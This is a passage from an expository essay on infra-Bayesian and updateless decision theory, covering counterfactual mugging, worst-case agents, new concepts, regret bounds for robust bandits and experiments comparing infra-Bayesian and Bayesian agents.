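A policy judged from a starting point can still respond to evidence. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to evaluating choices by a prior, using the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found evidence that they prefer hummus. The prior alone would still favor avocado. This is a good objection to judging single acts by the prior, but not to judging policies by it. If the prior probability of preferring avocado was 0.6, a policy of always choosing avocado gives them the sandwich they prefer 60% of the time, while a policy of tasting both and choosing the better one does so every time, if the tasting is reliable.

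*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, by Abram Demski, describes a harder case. An agent pays Omega in counterfactual mugging, and a week later Omega returns with the same request, based on the same coin toss. The calculation hasn't changed, because the agent's prior still gives each side of the coin a probability of 1/2. If Omega returns every week for a year, and each visit trades $10 for $100 in the other branch, the agent loses $520 in exchange for $5,200 in a branch it has known all year did not occur.

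A worst-case agent that puts the probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 also pays every week. Suppose this range was a mistake, and the coin was weighted to land heads 99% of the time. The agent would then lose an average of $8.90 per visit by paying. The later visits give it no further evidence about the coin, because there was only one toss. Anyone who thinks the agent should eventually stop paying must think its starting point can lose its authority.

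### New concepts and early commitments

Stuart Armstrong doubted that dynamic consistency matters much for limited agents that discover new kinds of situations and have to make fundamental changes to their models of the world. These changes are hard to reverse and depend on what the agent happens to discover. In Armstrong's view, the best arguments for consistency involve someone exploiting the agent with a series of bets, which requires the agent to return to something like its original situation. If it never does, removing every inconsistency may not be worth the effort. Armstrong suggested looking for a weaker requirement, that the agent should not lose too much by being inconsistent.

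In the coin example, inconsistency leads to a loss even without a series of bets. But Armstrong is right that consistency has downsides too. If the effort of calculating the off-history values outweighs what the agent would gain by keeping to its plan, the agent should not calculate them. An agent also cannot foresee a loss that it lacks the concepts to describe.

Kosoy saw no need for a weaker requirement when the theory already meets the stronger one, but accepted that practical algorithms might use simpler updates. For example, Kosoy suspects that an agent could forget everything except its current state and lose little, as long as it can always reach any state from any other. This may reduce computation, but it does not help with new concepts, because the consistency theorem compares plans over a fixed set of environments.

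An agent could treat a newly discovered environment as if it had been in the set from the start. Suppose it has already seen heads when it thinks of the third environment that rewards only "heads". It can work out that its plan would have earned 0 there after tails, and use this as the new environment's off-history value. It then says "heads". This applies Kosoy's treatment of the middle-aged convert to concepts. It works only if the old plan has a definite value in the new environment, and a plan described in the old concepts may not have one.

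Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that there is a basic trade-off between learning and commitment. In the game of chicken, two players each choose whether to be aggressive, and the worst outcome for both is when both are aggressive. A player could wait and be aggressive only if the other is not. This avoids conflict, but an opponent who knows about the strategy will be aggressive. Each player therefore has a reason to commit before learning about the other, and if both do so, they may end up in conflict. Soto also thinks most superintelligent AI systems are unlikely to settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

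Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop theories of this kind, replied that updateless agents can still learn. An updateless agent responds to information as its past self would have wanted, so it needs to stay ignorant only if someone would punish it for knowing. Soto agreed that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that just wants to maximize expected value according to a given prior. But Soto thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they could get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate.

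These positions are compatible. Yudkowsky is right that no other policy does better by the agent's own prior. Soto asks how well that policy does if the prior is poor, and an agent always has to choose its prior before it knows everything relevant.

A worst-case agent is less likely than a precise agent to make a reckless commitment. Suppose that aggression earns 1 against an opponent who yields and 0 against an aggressive one, while yielding earns 0.6 and 0.3 respectively. A precise agent commits to aggression if it thinks the opponent will yield with probability above 3/7. If two precise agents each put that probability at 1/2, both are aggressive and earn 0. If two worst-case agents each consider probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, both yield and earn 0.6. But an opponent who can predict that a worst-case agent will yield will be aggressive and leave it with only 0.3.

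### Treating computation as evidence

Soto's trade-off also applies to mathematical facts. Omega could replace the coin with the parity of the trillionth digit of pi. An agent that has not calculated the digit may give each parity a probability of 1/2 and want to commit to paying. After calculating it, the agent may find that there was never any chance of the reward.

Kosoy acknowledged that an agent's earlier self may have reason to trust its later self's reasoning more than its own. For such cases, Kosoy proposes Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent can run programs on a computer. The computer is part of the agent's environment, so a program's output is an observation like any other. The agent starts out uncertain about both the outside world and the outputs of programs, and learning about one can change its beliefs about the other.

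Someone who saw only the agent's beliefs about the outside world would see them change without apparent evidence. But the agent can't predict which way they will move, because if it could, it would already have changed them. The changes follow the usual update rule when the program outputs count as observations. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), a second AXRP interview, Kosoy says this approach can also handle an agent that considers building a smarter successor, at least in simple models.

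If an agent treats computation as evidence, its original plan also governs what it does after learning a mathematical fact. Suppose the coin in the example is replaced by a digit that the agent can calculate, with even for heads and odd for tails. After calculating that the digit is even, a consistent agent still counts what its plan would have earned if the digit had been odd, although that was never possible, so it says "tails".

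Kosoy's theory can represent such a branch. The agent starts with Knightian uncertainty about a program's output. To consider one output, it keeps only the members of its set that assign probability 0 to every other output. But here the choice of starting point also depends on how much mathematics the agent knew at the time.

Demski objected that an agent may rationally change its mind without anything it could identify as evidence, like a person who sleeps on a problem and wakes up with a firmer view. Kosoy replied that the agent can run any such way of reasoning as a program and observe its conclusions. Demski pointed out that this might take far more computation than reasoning that way directly.

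### Costs that a precise updateless agent shares

In an ordinary tree, a precise agent avoids most of these problems. Suppose it enters the room and gives world A a probability of 0.4. It expects 0.6 from saying "tails" and 0.4 from saying "heads", so it says "tails". The voice's story adds the same amount to the value of either answer, so the agent doesn't need to know whether the story is true. The agent can also treat any moment as its starting point without changing its choice, and its updated probabilities don't depend on its goals. A worst-case agent has none of these advantages, even when nothing is predicting it.

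The difference is much smaller when payoffs in one branch depend on what the agent would do in another. A precise updateless agent with a prior of 1/2 also pays Omega every week, and it has to trust what Omega says about the tails branch. It also has to choose a starting point before the toss, or before it calculated the digit of pi. It can still be certain that the coin landed heads, and this belief doesn't depend on its goals, but the belief no longer determines what it should do.

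New concepts are at least as difficult for a precise agent, which must spread all its probability over hypotheses it has already thought of. When it thinks of another, it must take probability from the old ones, and Bayes' rule does not determine how much. A worst-case agent has the same problem with its prior over partial hypotheses, but it may need to change that prior less often, because a partial hypothesis can remain true when the agent discovers something the hypothesis left open.

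## Pessimism, computation and experimental results

A partial hypothesis can leave almost any outcome open, including a catastrophe. Since some catastrophe is nearly always possible, an agent that plans for the worst might do nothing except prepare for it. One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work pointed out that anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, yet people do not choose policies by how well they would do in that case.

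### Meteors and wasted energy

In a comment on Kosoy and Appel's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), a reader described an agent playing a multi-armed bandit, a game of repeatedly choosing among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. A meteor might also crash through the ceiling and kill the agent. The reader wanted the agent to ignore the meteor in its calculations. Appel replied that the agent would in effect do so if it assigned 95% probability to the game behaving normally and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen.

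With ζ_i again as the prior weight of hypothesis i, and V_i(π) as the guarantee of policy π under it, two policies differ in value by

V(π) − V(π′) = Σ_i ζ_i · (V_i(π) − V_i(π′)).

If the meteor kills the agent whatever it does, the meteor hypothesis contributes 0, and the agent chooses as if the normal game were certain.

The reader answered that even a doomed agent has some things worth doing, such as saying tearful goodbyes. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

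| Policy | Normal game | Anything could happen | Prior of 95% and 5% | Both in one credal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play the game | 0.8 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Say goodbye | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.1 |

With the prior, the agent plays, and it would do so unless the meteor hypothesis had a weight above 5/6. If both possibilities are in one credal set, it says goodbye, however unlikely others think a meteor is. Appel accepted the reader's analysis of the second case but thought an agent should normally be in the first.

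An agent that gives a disaster a small prior weight can still take precautions that reduce its utility only slightly. If phoning its parents lowers the agent's utility by 0.001 in the normal game and raises it by 0.1 when a meteor is coming, a 5% weight on the meteor is enough to make it phone, which seems reasonable.

Another reader worried that the agent would burn the available energy in case a hidden, hostile superintelligence existed, since the superintelligence would need energy to do harm and burning it would improve the worst case. Kosoy and Appel call whatever selects the worst case "Murphy", but Appel warned against reasoning about Murphy as if it were a real opponent. Murphy is only a name for the minimum in the formula, and the agent's behavior depends on its hypotheses and how it weights them.

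Appel worked through a case with two hypotheses. Acting normally earns 1 in an ordinary world and 0 in a world where the possible harm grows with the available energy. Burning the energy earns c in either world. If the agent gives the ordinary world probability p, acting normally is worth p on average and burning the energy is worth c, so the agent acts normally when p is greater than c. If c is 0.2, for example, any probability above 20% is enough. Appel expected the best policy to be more flexible, and to start burning energy only if things began to go badly.

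Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with weight w can change the comparison between two policies by at most w. This limit gives less protection when the possible losses are huge. If a disaster is a thousand times as bad as an ordinary gain is good, fitting both on the scale shrinks the gain to about 0.001, so a disaster hypothesis with a weight of little more than 0.1% can decide what the agent does. This is Pascal's mugging, in which an agent gives in to improbable threats because the stakes are so high.

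Precise agents have the same problem. Appel considered a prior made up of hypotheses that each predict ruin unless the agent performs one particular sequence of actions. The agent performs the sequence required by the hypothesis with the highest prior weight, as would AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized Bayesian agent. Worst-case choice neither causes nor fixes this weakness.

### What the agent can learn

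Kosoy replied to the stroke example that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot know. One of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. If that limit holds, the agent can learn this and plan accordingly.

Appel illustrated the difference with two games in which the agent predicts coin tosses. In one, the coin has an unknown bias that never changes, so the agent can learn from past tosses and soon predict about as well as the bias allows. In the other, the bias may change before every toss, so the agent can learn nothing about the next toss from past ones.

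Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret and learnability more exactly for an agent that faces the same kind of decision T times. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) of distributions over outcomes to each action a. In every round, the environment may use any distribution in that set, and its choice may depend on earlier rounds. If f_M(a) is the guarantee of action a, the agent's regret on M is

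T · max_a f_M(a) − E[total reward],

evaluated in the environment that is worst for the agent among those consistent with M. A family of hypotheses is learnable if some algorithm keeps the regret on all of them below a constant times T^q, for some q less than 1. The average regret per round then shrinks to 0.

This definition compares the agent with one that knows the true hypothesis but not what the environment will do under that hypothesis. A more common definition uses the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid it because, in some problems with many steps per round, regret under that definition must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

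Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them does about as well as the most favorable true one allows. Suppose an agent plays the coin example many times and chooses one of the four definite plans each time. It has three hypotheses: the environment is always COPY, it is always REVERSE HEADS, or it may be either one in any round. If the environment is always COPY, the first and third hypotheses are both true. The third guarantees only 0.5 per round, but an agent with low regret on the first will learn to match the coin and earn nearly 1 per round. If the environment keeps switching unpredictably, the agent still averages at least about 0.5.

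This is a good answer to the objection that the agent never stops expecting the worst. It also explains Kosoy's response to a critic who thought an agent with Knightian uncertainty would attribute any pseudorandom numbers to a hostile superintelligence. The critic imagined the agent blowing up a physics laboratory because unexplained data had passed through an insecure computer. Kosoy replied that the agent does not begin with complete Knightian uncertainty about everything. No efficient algorithm can tell a good pseudorandom sequence from a random one, so a hypothesis that treats the numbers as random will work as well for this agent as for any other.

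But the reply depends on the agent having a suitable hypothesis. If every hypothesis leaves a particle's behavior completely open, the agent will keep planning for the worst the particle could do, however harmless it has been. Kosoy suggests building the prior from full descriptions of the world, giving simpler ones more weight and replacing each with a partial description that the agent can compute with. This sets the weights, but someone still has to decide what each partial description leaves out.

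Learning can also be too dangerous. Kosoy expects that something like the absence of traps (mistakes the agent can never recover from) is enough to make a family of hypotheses learnable. An agent that suspects an action might kill it cannot safely find out by trying, so it may avoid a harmless action forever and never discover its mistake. A precise agent faces the same difficulty, but its prior may make the risk look worth taking.

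### Why not assume the best?

Rohin Shah asked whether the theory needs the worst case. An agent could instead rate each policy by its best expected utility, with an infinite penalty for wrong predictions in place of the infinite reward of Nirvana. Kosoy agreed that this agent would make the same choice in Newcomb's problem. A wrong prediction could never be the best case, so this agent assumes that the predictor will be right.

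The optimist loses the worst-case agent's guarantee of earning at least the value it maximizes, because a plan's best-case value is only an upper bound on what the plan earns. In the coin example, matching the coin has a best-case value of 1, the highest of the four plans, so the optimist chooses it, but in REVERSE HEADS it earns 0.3.

Averaging over the set does not guarantee a minimum level of performance either. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained to Filan that a Bayesian whose prior is wrong about half the bits in a sequence may also fail to learn a simple pattern in the other half. Kosoy has also considered minimax regret, which chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. This rule is a case of maximin if hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility function.

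### The cost of computing the worst case

The reader who brought up the meteor also objected to evaluating every possibility just to find the worst. The exact infra-Bayesian update requires even more computation, because it also uses the off-history values.

Kosoy's conjecture that an agent could remember only its current state concerns Markov decision processes, in which that state contains everything relevant to what happens next. In the infra-Bayesian version, each action leads to a set of possible distributions over the next state. The conjecture is plausible for a patient agent that can always get from any state to any other, since it loses only the time it takes to recover from a bad choice. It would not help in a single round of the coin example, where an agent that forgets its off-history values says "heads" and cannot make up the loss.

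In some problems, the agent can forget its history without doing worse. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* gives an algorithm for decision processes with credal sets and a fixed number of steps. The algorithm finds an optimal policy that uses only the current state and the time. When the environment can choose a new distribution at every step, regardless of its earlier choices, the credal set is rectangular and prior-by-prior updating is enough.

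Researchers have made more progress on learning algorithms than on approximate updates. In 2021, Kosoy told Filan that regret bounds covered only toy settings. In 2024, Kosoy proved a regret bound for robust linear bandits, which are repeated decisions where each hypothesis restricts the possible outcome distributions by linear equations. The bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds and the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy reduced the dependence on the number of dimensions from quadratic to linear.

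They also studied multi-step decisions. For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, they bounded the regret over T episodes by about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, so the new bound is much lower once T is large enough to outweigh the other factors.

Part of the method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are inconsistent with it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. This prevents any bettor from winning indefinitely, so the predictions must eventually become consistent with every true hypothesis.

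The market can agree with a true hypothesis and still overestimate rewards. If the hypothesis gives an action an expected reward of at least 0.7, the market could keep predicting 0.9 while the action earned 0.8, and the bettor for that hypothesis would gain nothing. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

Their paper does not provide a fast algorithm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives one for the special case where the actions and outcomes each form a ball, in any number of dimensions. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds. Its regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on √T. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of T^(2/3), which the AI model GPT-6 Astra then improved using their notes.

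The learner keeps a region of the average outcomes it considers possible for each action. It starts with a small region, picks the action with the highest worst-case reward within it, and repeats that action. If the average outcome stays inside the region, the learner earns about as much as it expected. If it falls clearly outside, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a fixed factor, so the number of enlargements is at most roughly proportional to the logarithm of T.

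This learner is optimistic about what it has not yet seen. It takes the worst case only over the region it has built up so far and never has to discover harmful possibilities that the environment does not produce. An agent can therefore seek a worst-case guarantee without acting as if every conceivable harm were about to happen.

The problem becomes NP-hard with a small change, such as letting the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, or letting the actions form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). No polynomial-time algorithm then exists unless P equals NP. The simplex is an ordinary case, since it is the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes.

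In these cases, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find the action with the highest guarantee. Much of the difficulty comes from taking the minimum. If each action had a single expected outcome, the polytope problem would be ordinary linear programming, which computers solve efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which choosing an action is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning the hypothesis is hard.

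None of these learners carries off-history values from one round to the next. Their guarantees come from low total regret, which supports Kosoy's view that good learning algorithms matter more in practice than the exact update. In the multi-step problems, the agent picks a whole policy at the start of each episode, much as an updateless agent would, so the bounds do not show that an agent could safely use an update that takes less computation partway through an episode.

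### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a working agent for small problems with no changing state. The agent stores only the a-measures that can determine a worst case, much as a polygon can be stored as a list of its corners. At each step, it calculates the guarantee of every policy on a finite list, follows the one with the best guarantee, and updates by Kosoy and Appel's rule.

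The researchers first gave their agent a single a-measure with the same hypotheses and prior as an ordinary Bayesian agent. The two agents behaved identically in four bandit problems, as the theory predicts.

In a second test, the agent chose repeatedly between two arms. The first paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. In the least favorable case, it earns 0.3 less per round than the first arm would have paid. An agent that always pulls the first arm can earn 0.5 less per round than the second would have paid.

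That comparison depends on the choice of Bayesian agents, whose priors put all their probability on one corner of the range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm, so the test shows that a badly chosen prior can lead to poor results, but not that using a precise prior does.

The third test was Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α. The agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and both when it was below, which is optimal. The researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and its beliefs never changed.

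The most informative test used a bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was which but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The table compares its results with those of Bayesian agents that always chose the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the actual world.

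| Chance that a world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian with an accurate prior, but far better than one that was almost sure the world was safe. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true, hardly helped the Bayesian with the bad prior, whose catastrophe rate was still 64.5%.

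When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. These figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Under those assumptions, an agent in a safe world loses 0.4 each time it avoids the better arm, so a regret of 39.6 means it avoided that arm in 99 of the 100 rounds.

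This is the meteor problem with measured losses. The researchers put the safe and risky worlds in one set, so the agent could not discount the risk. An agent that instead gave the risky world a prior weight below about 4% would have pulled the better arm once it knew which arm was better. It would have done well in safe worlds and badly in risky ones, like the Bayesian with the same prior. Infra-Bayesianism allows either design, and the experiment cannot show which is right for a world whose risks nobody knows.

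Aryal and colleagues say that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time. They measure regret against the best policy for the actual environment, so this does not contradict the √T bounds. In the test with two ranges of probabilities, always pulling the second arm has zero regret by Appel and Kosoy's definition, since no policy can guarantee more than 0.4.

The code handles only finite sets of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and the researchers leave multi-step decisions to future work. Their experiments measure rewards, regret and catastrophes, but not dynamic consistency. The researchers do not check whether the agent's choice after an observation agrees with its earlier plan, or compare its update with prior-by-prior updating. The agent also never has the option to change its own decision rule.

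The coin example would make a simple test of both properties. The experimenters could limit the agents to definite answers and, before the toss, offer to sell them a device that forces them to say "tails". A prior-by-prior updater that foresees its later choice should buy the device, and an infra-Bayesian agent should not.
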